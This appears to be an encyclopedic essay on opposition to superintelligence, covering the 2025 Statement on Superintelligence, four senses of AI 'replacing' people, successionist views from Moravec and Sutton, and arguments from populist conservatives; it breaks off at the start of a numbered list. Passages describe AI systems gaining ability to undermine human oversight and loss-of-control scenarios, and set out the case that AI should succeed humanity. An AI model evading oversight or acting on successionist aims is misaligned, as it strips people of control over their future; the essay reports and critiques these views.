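# Opposition to superintelligence and the argument that AI will replace human beings

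## What is superintelligence, and what do its opponents mean by "replacement"?

Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that has worked since 2014 on extreme risks from new technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The *Statement* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

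More than 800 public figures had signed the petition at its launch, according to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban*. The Future of Life Institute's count of all signatures later passed 71,000, including 5,000 gathered by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, as well as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also named Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Transformer disclosed that the Future of Life Institute funds its publisher. Dastin's Reuters report, *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call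 for superintelligent AI ban*, described Bannon's support as a possible sign of unease on the populist right, at a time when people with Silicon Valley ties held influential posts in Trump's administration. Many in government and the technology industry had opposed similar proposals before, calling them unwarranted and bad for growth.

Two open letters from 2023 preceded the 2025 statement. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit that wrote one of them, describes its letter as an attempt to establish agreement that AI carries a risk of extinction, and the institute's earlier letter as a call to pause AI training for a set period. The 2025 statement specifies neither a period nor a mechanism. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, objected that it didn't explain how a moratorium would work, and that making one work would be hard. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of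 consensus can motivate people to develop the details. Both points seem right, but nobody has specified who would certify a scientific consensus, or what share of which public would count as buy-in.

The signatories also disagree somewhat about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in the institute's press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). That reading fits the condition about safety but fits the one about public buy-in rather badly, since the public could still refuse a system that passed every safety test.

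### From AI to superintelligence

American law defines artificial intelligence broadly. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarizes the definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Both a spam filter and the most advanced chatbot would seem to qualify. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a much narrower class that includes only AI that can do about any cognitive task a capable human can do. Superintelligence is more capable still, and is compared with the best people in every field.

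Sources differ on where superintelligence begins. The preamble to the statement describes machines that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release specifies only "most" cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes AI "vastly more capable than humans". In Congress, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, sets a lower threshold and would prohibit systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That includes much of what others call AGI, so a person could consistently sign the statement and oppose the bill.

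The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey that Bengio chairs, reported in February that AI systems showed more advanced planning than a year before and a greater ability to undermine human oversight. Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* noted that systems were improving rapidly but still produced "hallucinations" (confident falsehoods) and remained hard to control. Because AI is advancing quickly, these descriptions from February probably understate what systems could do by the autumn.

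Defenders of the safety condition often use the term alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers, or humanity, intend. Those intentions can differ, so a system might do exactly what its owner wants while most other people wish it would not. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Russell argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that alignment, more than intelligence itself, is the central challenge of advanced AI.

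Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term when regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. To cause this, a system would need certain abilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans, and a tendency to use them against its overseers, which misalignment makes more likely. Experts disagree widely about how probable loss of control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it if the disruption is large enough, just as a city can lose control of its traffic when every signal fails.

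Many signatories who ask for a prohibition on superintelligence also ask for more AI. The work of Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, explains most clearly why the two requests can be consistent. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports his view that the danger comes from combining high autonomy (the system acts without a person directing it), generality (it works across many fields) and intelligence (it pursues its goals effectively). A program may predict the shapes of proteins better than any chemist, but it does only one kind of thing, and only when somebody runs it. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore relies on the same distinction when he asks for "powerful AI tools that help cure diseases" and calls the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral".

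### Four meanings of replacement

Aguirre complained in the press release that companies are racing toward AI "designed to replace people". Prince Harry, another signatory, wrote that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it". Neither specified what AI would replace people *as*, and "replace" covers at least four different complaints.

The most familiar kind of replacement is at work, where an employer gets from software what it used to pay a person to do. The first concern listed in the statement's preamble is "human economic obsolescence". The Remote Labor Index, a test that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in the same month as the statement, uses real computer-based projects from fields such as architecture, product design and video game development. For example, it tests whether an AI agent can complete a whole job that a client would otherwise have paid a human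 to do.

People can also lose authority over decisions while keeping their jobs. In a benefits office, for example, an official might sign every decision an AI system recommends, because there are too many to check and the system is usually right. The official is still employed, but human judgement no longer plays a part in the decisions. This is replacement of authority, and loss of control is its extreme form. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, had the extreme form in mind when he wrote that people must control technology and not the reverse. The benefits office is a milder case but in one way a more awkward one, because the managers chose to hand over control and the system did what they asked.

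Opponents also worry about AI replacing human relationships, and the standard example is companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. In March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis directed Florida's agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting AI harms, both aimed at dangerous companion apps. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt raised a similar worry when he signed the statement, asking whether AI needs to "imitate humans" and "groom our kids". He also claimed that this is what technology companies mean by "superintelligence", which goes well beyond the word's definition. A chatbot can take the place of a friend without superhuman ability, perhaps just by being available in the middle of the night.

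The largest claim is replacement of the species, in which AI takes humanity's place, either because humans die out or because they give way to machines as their successors. The last item in the preamble's list is "potential human extinction". Extinction can happen without replacement, since an engineered virus could kill everyone and replace no one. Opponents of superintelligence tend to treat the two as the same because, in the scenario they fear, AI systems are still operating after humans are gone.

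A person can accept one of these and reject another. Moore wants disease-curing tools quickly, though they would presumably do some work that laboratory staff do now, but he rejects autonomous machines that nobody can control. A warehouse worker might hold roughly the opposite view, regarding extinction as science fiction and warehouse robots as an urgent problem. Someone else may be glad to give up their job, given a decent income, and still insist that human judges decide criminal cases. Even among those who signed, Bengio wrote about what it would take to "safely advance toward superintelligence", while the historian Yuval Noah Harari called it "completely unnecessary".

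The differences affect what would count as a solution. If researchers solved alignment, so that a superintelligence reliably did what people asked, most of the reason to fear extinction through loss of control would be gone. The objection about work would remain and might get stronger, because workers are worried about a machine that does their job well and obediently. The same applies to the benefits office. The statement's safety condition therefore addresses the concerns of only some of the people who signed it, and the rest have to rely on the condition about public buy-in. Even that condition doesn't fully address an objection of principle, since a believer who thinks it wrong to build such a machine would presumably still think so after a majority had been won over. A prohibition on superintelligence, taken literally, also wouldn't cover today's companion apps.

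### Populism, frames and an official new name

Journalists describe both Bannon on the right and Bernie Sanders on the left as populists. Political scientists generally define the word more precisely. Under a definition that Cas Mudde proposed in 2004 and many of his colleagues have adopted, populists see society as divided between a pure people and a corrupt elite, and believe that politics should express the people's general will. Mudde calls populism a "thin" ideology because it leaves most policy questions open, so it can be combined with nationalism or socialism. For populists of either kind, the few very rich companies developing AI are an obvious elite. But criticizing those companies is not in itself populist. Aguirre complains that AI developers never asked humanity for permission, and one could accept this point about consent without believing that the people are virtuous or the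 developers corrupt.

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. This definition owes most to Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, who in 1993 described framing as making some aspects of a situation more salient than others and included moral judgement among its functions. People can frame the same AI system in different ways. If the problem is unemployment, the likely culprit is the employer who bought the system, and labour law is a likely remedy. If the problem is loss of control, attention moves to the laboratory that trained the system and to whether anyone should be allowed to train its successor. The word "replacement" fits both frames, which makes it convenient for a coalition whose members have different concerns.

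A name can influence how people see a technology, and in September 2026 the US government changed the one it uses for AI. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". He also asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence"; more than 50,000 replied and 65% preferred "super", according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*. On 29 September he signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits.

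The order's stated reason for the new name is that current systems far exceed what anyone envisaged when the field was named. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, which printed the full text, describes the aim as improving the image of a technology that many Americans blame for high electricity prices and lost jobs. The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever the existing statute counts as artificial intelligence, so the term includes even spam filters.

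Little changes in practice for anyone outside the executive branch. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis of what became Executive Order 14434, points out that the order alters no statute, places no duties on private parties and carries no penalty. The order also gives White House staff 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which could matter later but which only Congress could enact. Trump has gone further in his own remarks, posting on 8 October that the White House considers people who still use the old term "THE ENEMY". After the midterm elections he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, would soon make the new term mandatory. A binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking process and could face a challenge on free-speech grounds, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans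 to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, thought the new name unlikely to catch on unless technology leaders adopted it, because "super intelligence" already has a specific technical meaning. The confusion matters to opponents of superintelligence because a ban on "super intelligence" under the federal definition would outlaw the medical tools that Moore and Aguirre want as well as the machines they fear. On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains voluntary commitments to controls and audits for frontier models, the most advanced systems that companies are training and deploying. The accord's title could also mislead readers, since it includes no commitment to stop short of superintelligence in the sense that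 Hinton, Bannon and Benanti signed against.

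## Do the people building AI intend to replace humans?

Aguirre's complaint that companies are racing toward AI "designed to replace people" is a claim about their intentions. A developer could put millions of people out of work without wanting to, or could predict that machines will outlast humanity and dread it. Some of the best-known quotations on this subject are predictions or warnings, and only a few describe what the speaker hopes for.

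### Successionism

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to succeed humanity. The idea of machine successors is much older than computers. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". He treated machines as a new kingdom of life whose evolution depends on their usefulness to people, and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected people to live under the machines roughly as horses and dogs live under people. The machines would probably treat people kindly, since they would need people to repair them and build more.

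But Butler's letter ends with a call for "war to the death" against every machine. He adds that if people find such a war impossible, their servitude has already begun. It is hard to know how much of this he meant, since the letter also has a footnote tracing the evolution of the tobacco pipe. If he meant it literally, he predicted that machines would succeed humans and opposed it.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the replacement of humans by machines. His book *Mind Children* (1988) describes a future in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" have usurped it. A year later he called himself an author who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century", a line quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. His argument rests mostly on comparing robots to children. He told Wired magazine in a 1995 interview, kept in Elon University's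 collection of predictions, that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation means the extinction of its parents. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his online synopsis of a later book, *Robot*, he recommends giving the machines "every advantage" and says people should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He wanted people to have a comfortable retirement first, with "tame" superintelligences looking after them for a while, but thought the long-term future would belong to "wild" ones that nobody could constrain.

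The most distinguished successionist today is Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports him saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". The first phrase appears word for word in Moravec's synopsis, so Sutton was probably quoting him. He argued in a Toronto lecture that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* In the abstract for a Los Angeles lecture, *The future of AI* (2026), he recommends embracing AI as the universe's next big step, "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

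Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, has had far more power over the industry than Sutton, but the public knows his views on succession only from other people's accounts. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, recalled in his book *Life 3.0* that Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution (Landymore, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*). Elon Musk testified about Page in April 2026, when he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its non-profit mission. He said that Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over future digital life, and that OpenAI exists because of that remark (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

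Neither witness is neutral, since Musk's lawsuit depended on OpenAI having had a high-minded origin and Tegmark's institute campaigns against superintelligence. Retellings also give different dates for the quarrel. Business Insider's *Larry Page accused Elon Musk of favoring human species over digital life* (2023) puts it in 2015, while Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, which follows Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, puts it in 2013. The gist is consistent enough that Page probably did say something of the kind. But Business Insider also reports that he expected humans to merge with machines, which is different from machines displacing them.

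In August 2014 Musk wrote another much-quoted line, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. In April 2025 he wrote that humanity "increasingly appears" to be one. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* prints both posts and raises the possibility that he has given up. That reading suits the essay's own argument, which defends succession. Musk had stopped saying that he hoped otherwise, but he did not state an aim in either post.

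### The case for succession

Sutton explained his reasoning in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that no government or organization speaks for humanity, so there is no consensus about how to run the world. He also argues that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. From these four premises he concludes that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable.

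The conclusion is much weaker than it sounds because the phrase "or augmented humans" covers a world in which people improve themselves and stay in charge. The premise about consensus is also a doubtful reason to think the outcome is inevitable, since countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer while agreeing on very little else. Even if the outcome were inevitable, that wouldn't be a reason to welcome it.

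Sutton's second argument is that living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas engineers can understand a designed mind and improve it deliberately. He considers the move from copying to design one of the universe's four great stages, after stars, planets and life, although his list begins with dust. He says people can choose to see AIs as offspring or as strangers, and he recommends taking pride in them. He also thinks humanity's record is bad enough that people should be open to change.

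The word "speciesism" suggests what seems to be the best argument for succession, though Sutton doesn't quite make it. Philosophers who defend animals' interests use it to mean giving a creature's suffering less weight merely because of its species. If digital minds can suffer and flourish, the same reasoning applies to them. If they could also live much richer lives than ours, and in far greater numbers, a future full of them might contain more of what matters than a human one, and insisting on humans anyway would look like loyalty to one's own kind.

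The main reply is that even if a digital mind's interests count as much as a person's, that doesn't justify displacing several billion people for the sake of digital minds, just as a couple wouldn't be justified in abandoning their child to have two happier ones. The argument also depends on the machines being conscious, which nobody currently knows how to establish. If they aren't, the successor civilization might contain nobody for whom things go well or badly.

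Patel also pointed out to Sutton that Nazis were human, and that nobody would be comfortable handing power to a generation of them just because they were kin. He asked what values the AI successors would have, just as a Russian who disliked the tsar should have asked what kind of revolution would replace him. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, and suggested that people concentrate on their own lives and families instead of trying to control the far future. But he agreed that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called very important.

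Sutton's concession is a large one, because it is hard to see how succession could be voluntary while most people object to it. What he accepts here is close to the strong public buy-in that the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for. Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who promotes successionism, sets a different kind of condition. He regards humanity's eventual exit as proper as long as what follows is good enough, and on his podcast *The Trajectory* he asks what would make an AI a "worthy successor".

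### Automating work

Developers have been much more open about replacing labour. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't propose that anyone should lose a job, and it commits OpenAI to making AGI benefit everybody. But by this definition, OpenAI will have succeeded in building AGI only when software does most paid work better than the people now doing it. Employers would then need a reason other than performance to keep them. So OpenAI is aiming for the *capacity* to replace most workers, whatever it hopes will happen to them.

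A few start-ups have dropped the distinction. Mechanize, which launched in 2025, announced that its goal was the full automation of work, and it estimated its potential market as the total wages paid worldwide, about $60 trillion a year. Its founders expect automation to create enormous abundance. Artisan, which sells an AI sales agent, put up billboards in San Francisco that read "Stop Hiring Humans". Its chief executive later explained that the slogan was meant to get attention and that the company was still hiring. The slogan is therefore poor evidence of what he wants, though it does suggest that he expected customers to find the idea appealing.

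In May 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. He meant this as a warning, though it can sound like a business plan out of context, and he complained that companies and politicians were sugar-coating what was coming.

Critics can fairly answer that Anthropic sells the systems Amodei was warning about. Someone who foresees a harm and carries on is responsible for at least part of it, even if he would prefer to avoid it. Amodei's defence is roughly that other companies would build the technology anyway and that honest warnings give governments time to prepare. Whether or not it succeeds, this is a defence against a charge of recklessness, which is different from Aguirre's charge that replacement is the purpose.

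### Hesitation

Some prominent figures' answers fit neither description. In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated so long that Douthat remarked on it. When Douthat asked again, Thiel said yes, then began discussing transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. He seemed to want people to transform themselves much more radically than medicine now allows.

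The clip spread widely, usually without the "yes". Thiel seems to have been unsure what would count as the human race enduring if people changed themselves beyond recognition. That is a real philosophical question, although most people could answer Douthat's version of it immediately. *Ideas Without Love*, a very critical Techdirt essay on the interview, concedes that Thiel said nothing "overtly monstrous" but objects that so powerful a man discussed such things with such detachment. Thiel invests in technology companies but doesn't run an AI laboratory, so his hesitation is weak evidence of what the laboratories intend.

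Musk does run an AI company, and he has expressed a similar view. He thinks AI will "most likely" be good for humanity, but said in July 2025 that he would want to be around to see it even if it turned out badly (Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). An opponent of superintelligence might find this more troubling than Sutton's philosophy. Curiosity could keep someone building a thing he believes is dangerous, even without a theory of cosmic evolution.

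### Builders who reject replacement

Several leading developers have said that they fear human extinction. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Both remarks appear in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues against building superintelligence at all, so they are unlikely to have been chosen to flatter either man. People who fear an outcome can still cause it, but these remarks are evidence against the view that people in the industry want humanity gone.

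Companies also say their products should strengthen people. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg promised that Meta would build "personal superintelligence" to help individuals pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with others in the industry who, he said, want to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on handouts. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, adopted the phrase "humanist superintelligence" that November. Such statements are easy to make, and Zuckerberg was partly criticizing his competitors, but the head of a leading AI company was making the same accusation as Aguirre.

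Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argues that separating AI from people makes systems dangerous and unproductive, and that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, 2025). If he is right about productivity, companies have a commercial reason to augment people rather than replace them. The founders of Mechanize are building their business on the opposite assumption.

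Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave the clearest rejection on 22 November 2026. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote in a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He wanted technology that gives all humans "greater agency and empowerment", and thought the whole industry would probably have to leave the "default path" to achieve it. The next day he added that the path "is not inevitable". As evidence of Meta's good faith, he cited its months-long delay of its Muse model and Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to devote most of their computing power to serving people rather than to self-improving AI (ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026)).

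Wang writes mainly about authority and much less about work. He expects AI to become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field, "vastly outperforming the best humans". It isn't obvious what most professionals would then be employed to do, however much agency they had. Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* observed that he also doesn't say whether Meta is itself on the default path. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the post's main point but complained that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should step in. Fithian wrote in his own post that the obvious alternative is to stop training new frontier models and negotiate with China, but that this "would mean taking power out of industry leaders' hands" (Common Dreams reported the exchange). Someone can sincerely reject a handover and still work for a company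 that is helping to cause one.

### Is the talk of superintelligence a bid for power?

Other critics think that even debating whether AI's builders want to replace humanity gives the builders too much credit. James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that executives who warn of catastrophe cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that conveniently requires vast investment and little regulation. Meanwhile, he argues, the public debates hypothetical machines and neglects the warehouse workers whose movements algorithms already dictate.

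O'Sullivan's best evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board, which was supposed to put the mission first, dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while the board members who had opposed him resigned. He concludes that the company sets aside its talk of saving humanity whenever it conflicts with the interests of capital. The episode supports a claim about who holds power at OpenAI, but it is much weaker evidence that people there don't believe what they say about superintelligence, since employees might have thought Altman was the person most likely to get it right.

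The accusation of self-interest can also be made against almost any side. Sutton said in Shanghai in September 2025 that "certain organizations and people that benefit from it" were exaggerating and stoking fear of AI (Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025)). O'Sullivan could make a similar charge about Sutton's talk of inevitability. But the profitability of a belief is weak evidence about whether it is true, and Moravec was announcing humanity's last century when there was almost no AI industry.

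O'Sullivan is more convincing about inevitability. He argues that when executives describe superintelligence as a natural force, they hide the decisions about money and research that would produce it. His criticism applies to Sutton's argument, since three of its four premises predict what will happen without mentioning anyone who decides. Wang, who is well placed to know how such decisions are made, also called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable "lazy".

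O'Sullivan's suggestion that human-level AI is always a couple of decades away has held up less well. Two days before Wang's post, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Anthropic's Claude. Free Press Journal cites a report that independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid. One proof isn't superintelligence, but it makes it harder to defend O'Sullivan's claim that academic safety research lends its authority to "speculative fiction".

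The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without relying on anyone's motives. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked because owners had to reorganize them around it. They expect people to spend more of their working time supervising AI, and warn that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers would concentrate power. If AI spreads as slowly as they expect, even a company that intends to replace its workers will do so slowly, and governments will have time to respond.

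### How many builders hold these views?

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI developers on whether they want machines to succeed humanity, so estimates are based on impressions. In the Wall Street Journal, David Price called people untroubled by the prospect "cheerful apocalyptics" and judged theirs "a niche position in the AI world", though one with influential believers (Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the passage). Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who knows many of the people concerned, told Price that only a small number of people think humans should get out of the way, but that they hold "stations of great influence". Landymore's headline about industry figures "secretly hoping" for extinction goes well beyond this evidence. Sutton and Faggella speak openly, and they mostly express a willingness to accept humanity's displacement if something better follows.

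The aim of building systems that could do most human work is much more common. OpenAI includes it in the official definition of its goal, and Zuckerberg attributes a version of it to his competitors generally. Very few companies, perhaps only start-ups like Mechanize, say they want these systems to replace workers. Of the developers quoted here, only the successionists say that AI *should* take over society's decisions. Wang worries that the industry's default path could lead to that outcome without anyone having chosen it.

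## What do right-wing populists argue?

Much of the intellectual right around Donald Trump develops its positions at the National Conservatism Conference, or NatCon, which has met since 2019. About 1,200 people registered for the fifth conference, in Washington in September 2025, including many who worked in Trump's administration. Nguyen reported in The Verge's *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* that nearly half the panels dealt explicitly with technology, and that nearly every speaker distrusted the industry. Trump was on better terms with it. Brad Littlejohn noted in WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* that on 4 September, while speakers at the conference denounced AI companies, two dozen technology leaders were preparing to dine with Trump a few blocks away.

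### Hawley on the common man

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, gave the most systematic speech against AI that day. He opened with the epic of Gilgamesh, a Mesopotamian king who finds a plant that restores youth and then loses it to a serpent. Hawley thinks the story shows that human dignity is bound up with frailty. He thinks Silicon Valley's leaders have resumed the king's search, and that money alone can't explain their fervour. He says many of them quietly believe that AI will "reinvent human existence".

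Hawley argues that the American republic rests on the common man, on "his worth and his liberty", and that transhumanism denies his worth while AI threatens his liberty. He defends the two claims separately, and his argument about liberty is much stronger than his argument about worth.

On human worth, Hawley mainly cites Julian Huxley, the British biologist and eugenicist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. Huxley wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings", and Hawley reads this as an admission that only an elite would reach the new kind of existence. He adds that transhumanists want to overcome common limits, common weaknesses and common lives, and so want to replace "the common" with something else, "which means replacing common people". He sees no place in a world of silicon for farmers and construction workers, who make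 their living with their bodies.

Huxley's essay doesn't quite support this. "A few of us" refers to the people who had so far understood evolution, and Huxley goes on to say that the species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". Given his eugenics, one might reasonably distrust that promise. But overcoming common weaknesses doesn't imply replacing common people either. A vaccine overcomes a common weakness without replacing the farmer who takes it. Hawley would need to show that only the rich will get the new enhancements, or that supporters of enhancement want to be rid of everyone else, but he mostly asserts both.

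Hawley's argument about liberty is that AI will shift more power from the public to technology companies. He thinks the innovations of the past twenty years have already done this, and he says the companies addict children to their phones, record what people do online and sell their attention without real consent. He expects AI to go further by removing paid work, which he regards as the basis of independence. He cites Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs and predicts that self-driving vehicles will put America's 3.5 million truckers out of work "near instantly", with factory and service workers to follow. He concludes that a man who can't find work isn't free, because he can't support a family or provide for his future.

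"Near instantly" is surely too fast, since companies have to buy the vehicles and states have to allow them on the road. But a slower loss of the same jobs would still be a problem for liberty as Hawley understands it. He also says that AI is fulfilling transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". He doesn't seem to notice that if the effect is the same whatever developers believe, his argument about liberty doesn't depend on transhumanism and doesn't need Gilgamesh or Huxley.

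### Bannon and Allen on who decides

Bannon's argument is shorter. "Who decides what direction we go?" he asked Jon Stokes, a technology writer and entrepreneur, in an interview for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*. He offered two candidates, the "tech bros" and the American people. In his closing remarks at NatCon he allowed that AI could have "tremendous upsides", but said that nobody understands the downside and that he doubted the developers' loyalty to the United States. (He also called them "folks on the spectrum", which insults autistic people and adds nothing to his case.)

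Bannon told Stokes that once a country has gone down this path, "it can't be reversed". This makes consent more urgent, because voters might be unable to get rid of a superintelligence the way they can repeal a bad tax. It also helps answer the objection that hundreds of millions of people have in a sense already voted for AI by using ChatGPT, since somebody who asks a chatbot for a recipe hasn't agreed to whatever its makers build next.

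A harder problem for populists is that Americans elected Trump, and his administration has mostly chosen light regulation. Bannon can reply that technology companies have captured the White House, or that nobody voted on AI in 2024. Both replies have some merit, but "the people should decide" still isn't by itself an argument for restraint, since the people or their representatives could decide to go ahead.

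Joe Allen, a former concert lighting and sound rigger with a degree in religion and science from Boston University, covers transhumanism for Bannon's *War Room* podcast. Gold's *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular* (2026) reports that he objects less to modern technology than to the idea of AI as a "god" that knows better than people what is good and true. In March 2026 he told several hundred worshippers at a Dallas megachurch that the "tech elite" wanted to replace God with a "religion of AI". His book *Dark Aeon*, quoted in Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025), describes transhumanism as "the great merger of humankind with the Machine". Salvo's *The Theocracy of Machines* summarizes a related argument he made about Musk and the musician Grimes, that a spiritual order in which humans submit to machines lies behind the dream of rule by technical experts. Allen is more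 worried about ordinary people losing their own judgement than about them losing their living to AI, which is Hawley's concern.

Allen's evidence is better than Hawley's because much of it concerns what living people have paid for. Blaze Media's *'The Emperor vs. the Twink'* reports a Nashville talk in which he listed Altman's investments in a company working on synthetic eggs, another that screens embryos and a third developing ways to link brains to AI. For Musk he cited Neuralink, which makes brain implants, and the Optimus robots, which Musk expects to outnumber people by three or four to one. These projects show that both men are interested in changing what human beings are, but not that the projects belong to a single plan. Screening embryos has little to do with superintelligence, and a brain implant that helps people keep up with AI is at least an attempt to stop machines leaving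 them behind.

Allen told Weiss (2026), in *Two Drinks With. . . Steve Bannon’s ‘Transhumanist Editor’*, that he works "proudly" in the tradition of the Satanic Panic. During that panic, in the 1980s and 1990s, juries convicted innocent people of ritual abuse on almost no evidence.

### Miller's "false god"

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, told NatCon that superintelligence is a "false god" that would threaten human survival and ruin education, work, marriage and religion. He puts the chance that it would doom humanity well above 50 percent. But he finds that audiences dismiss this risk as remote, so he spent most of the speech on what would happen if people survived and the industry got the future it hopes for. Most of his objections would therefore still apply if alignment were solved.

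Miller says that students already use chatbots to avoid learning, and that he has gone back to pencil-and-paper tests. A superintelligent tutor might teach brilliantly, but its makers would choose its values, and he expects those to be the secular values of the San Francisco Bay Area. He argues that a machine that can learn any job faster than a person would also take the new jobs that economists usually say technology will create. Families would then live on payments from the state, and husbands and wives would no longer depend on each other economically. He expects artificial partners to be so attentive that no human could compete, and he thinks people would worship an all-knowing machine that could not offer them love or salvation.

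Miller is right that if machines could learn everything faster and do it more cheaply, retraining wouldn't help many people, although some customers would presumably still want a human priest or nurse. People disagree about whether and when such machines will exist. His complaint about tutors is weaker, because he objects to who chooses the values, and a church could commission its own tutor. Like Aguirre, he accepts AI that does only one thing, and he advises a start-up that uses AI to match couples who want marriage and children. But a ban on superintelligence would not remove the chatbots that his students use to cheat.

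### The common argument

The four men emphasize different things, but one argument runs through most of what they say:

1. Ordinary people have a worth that doesn't depend on intelligence or output, and authority over the country belongs to them. (Moral)
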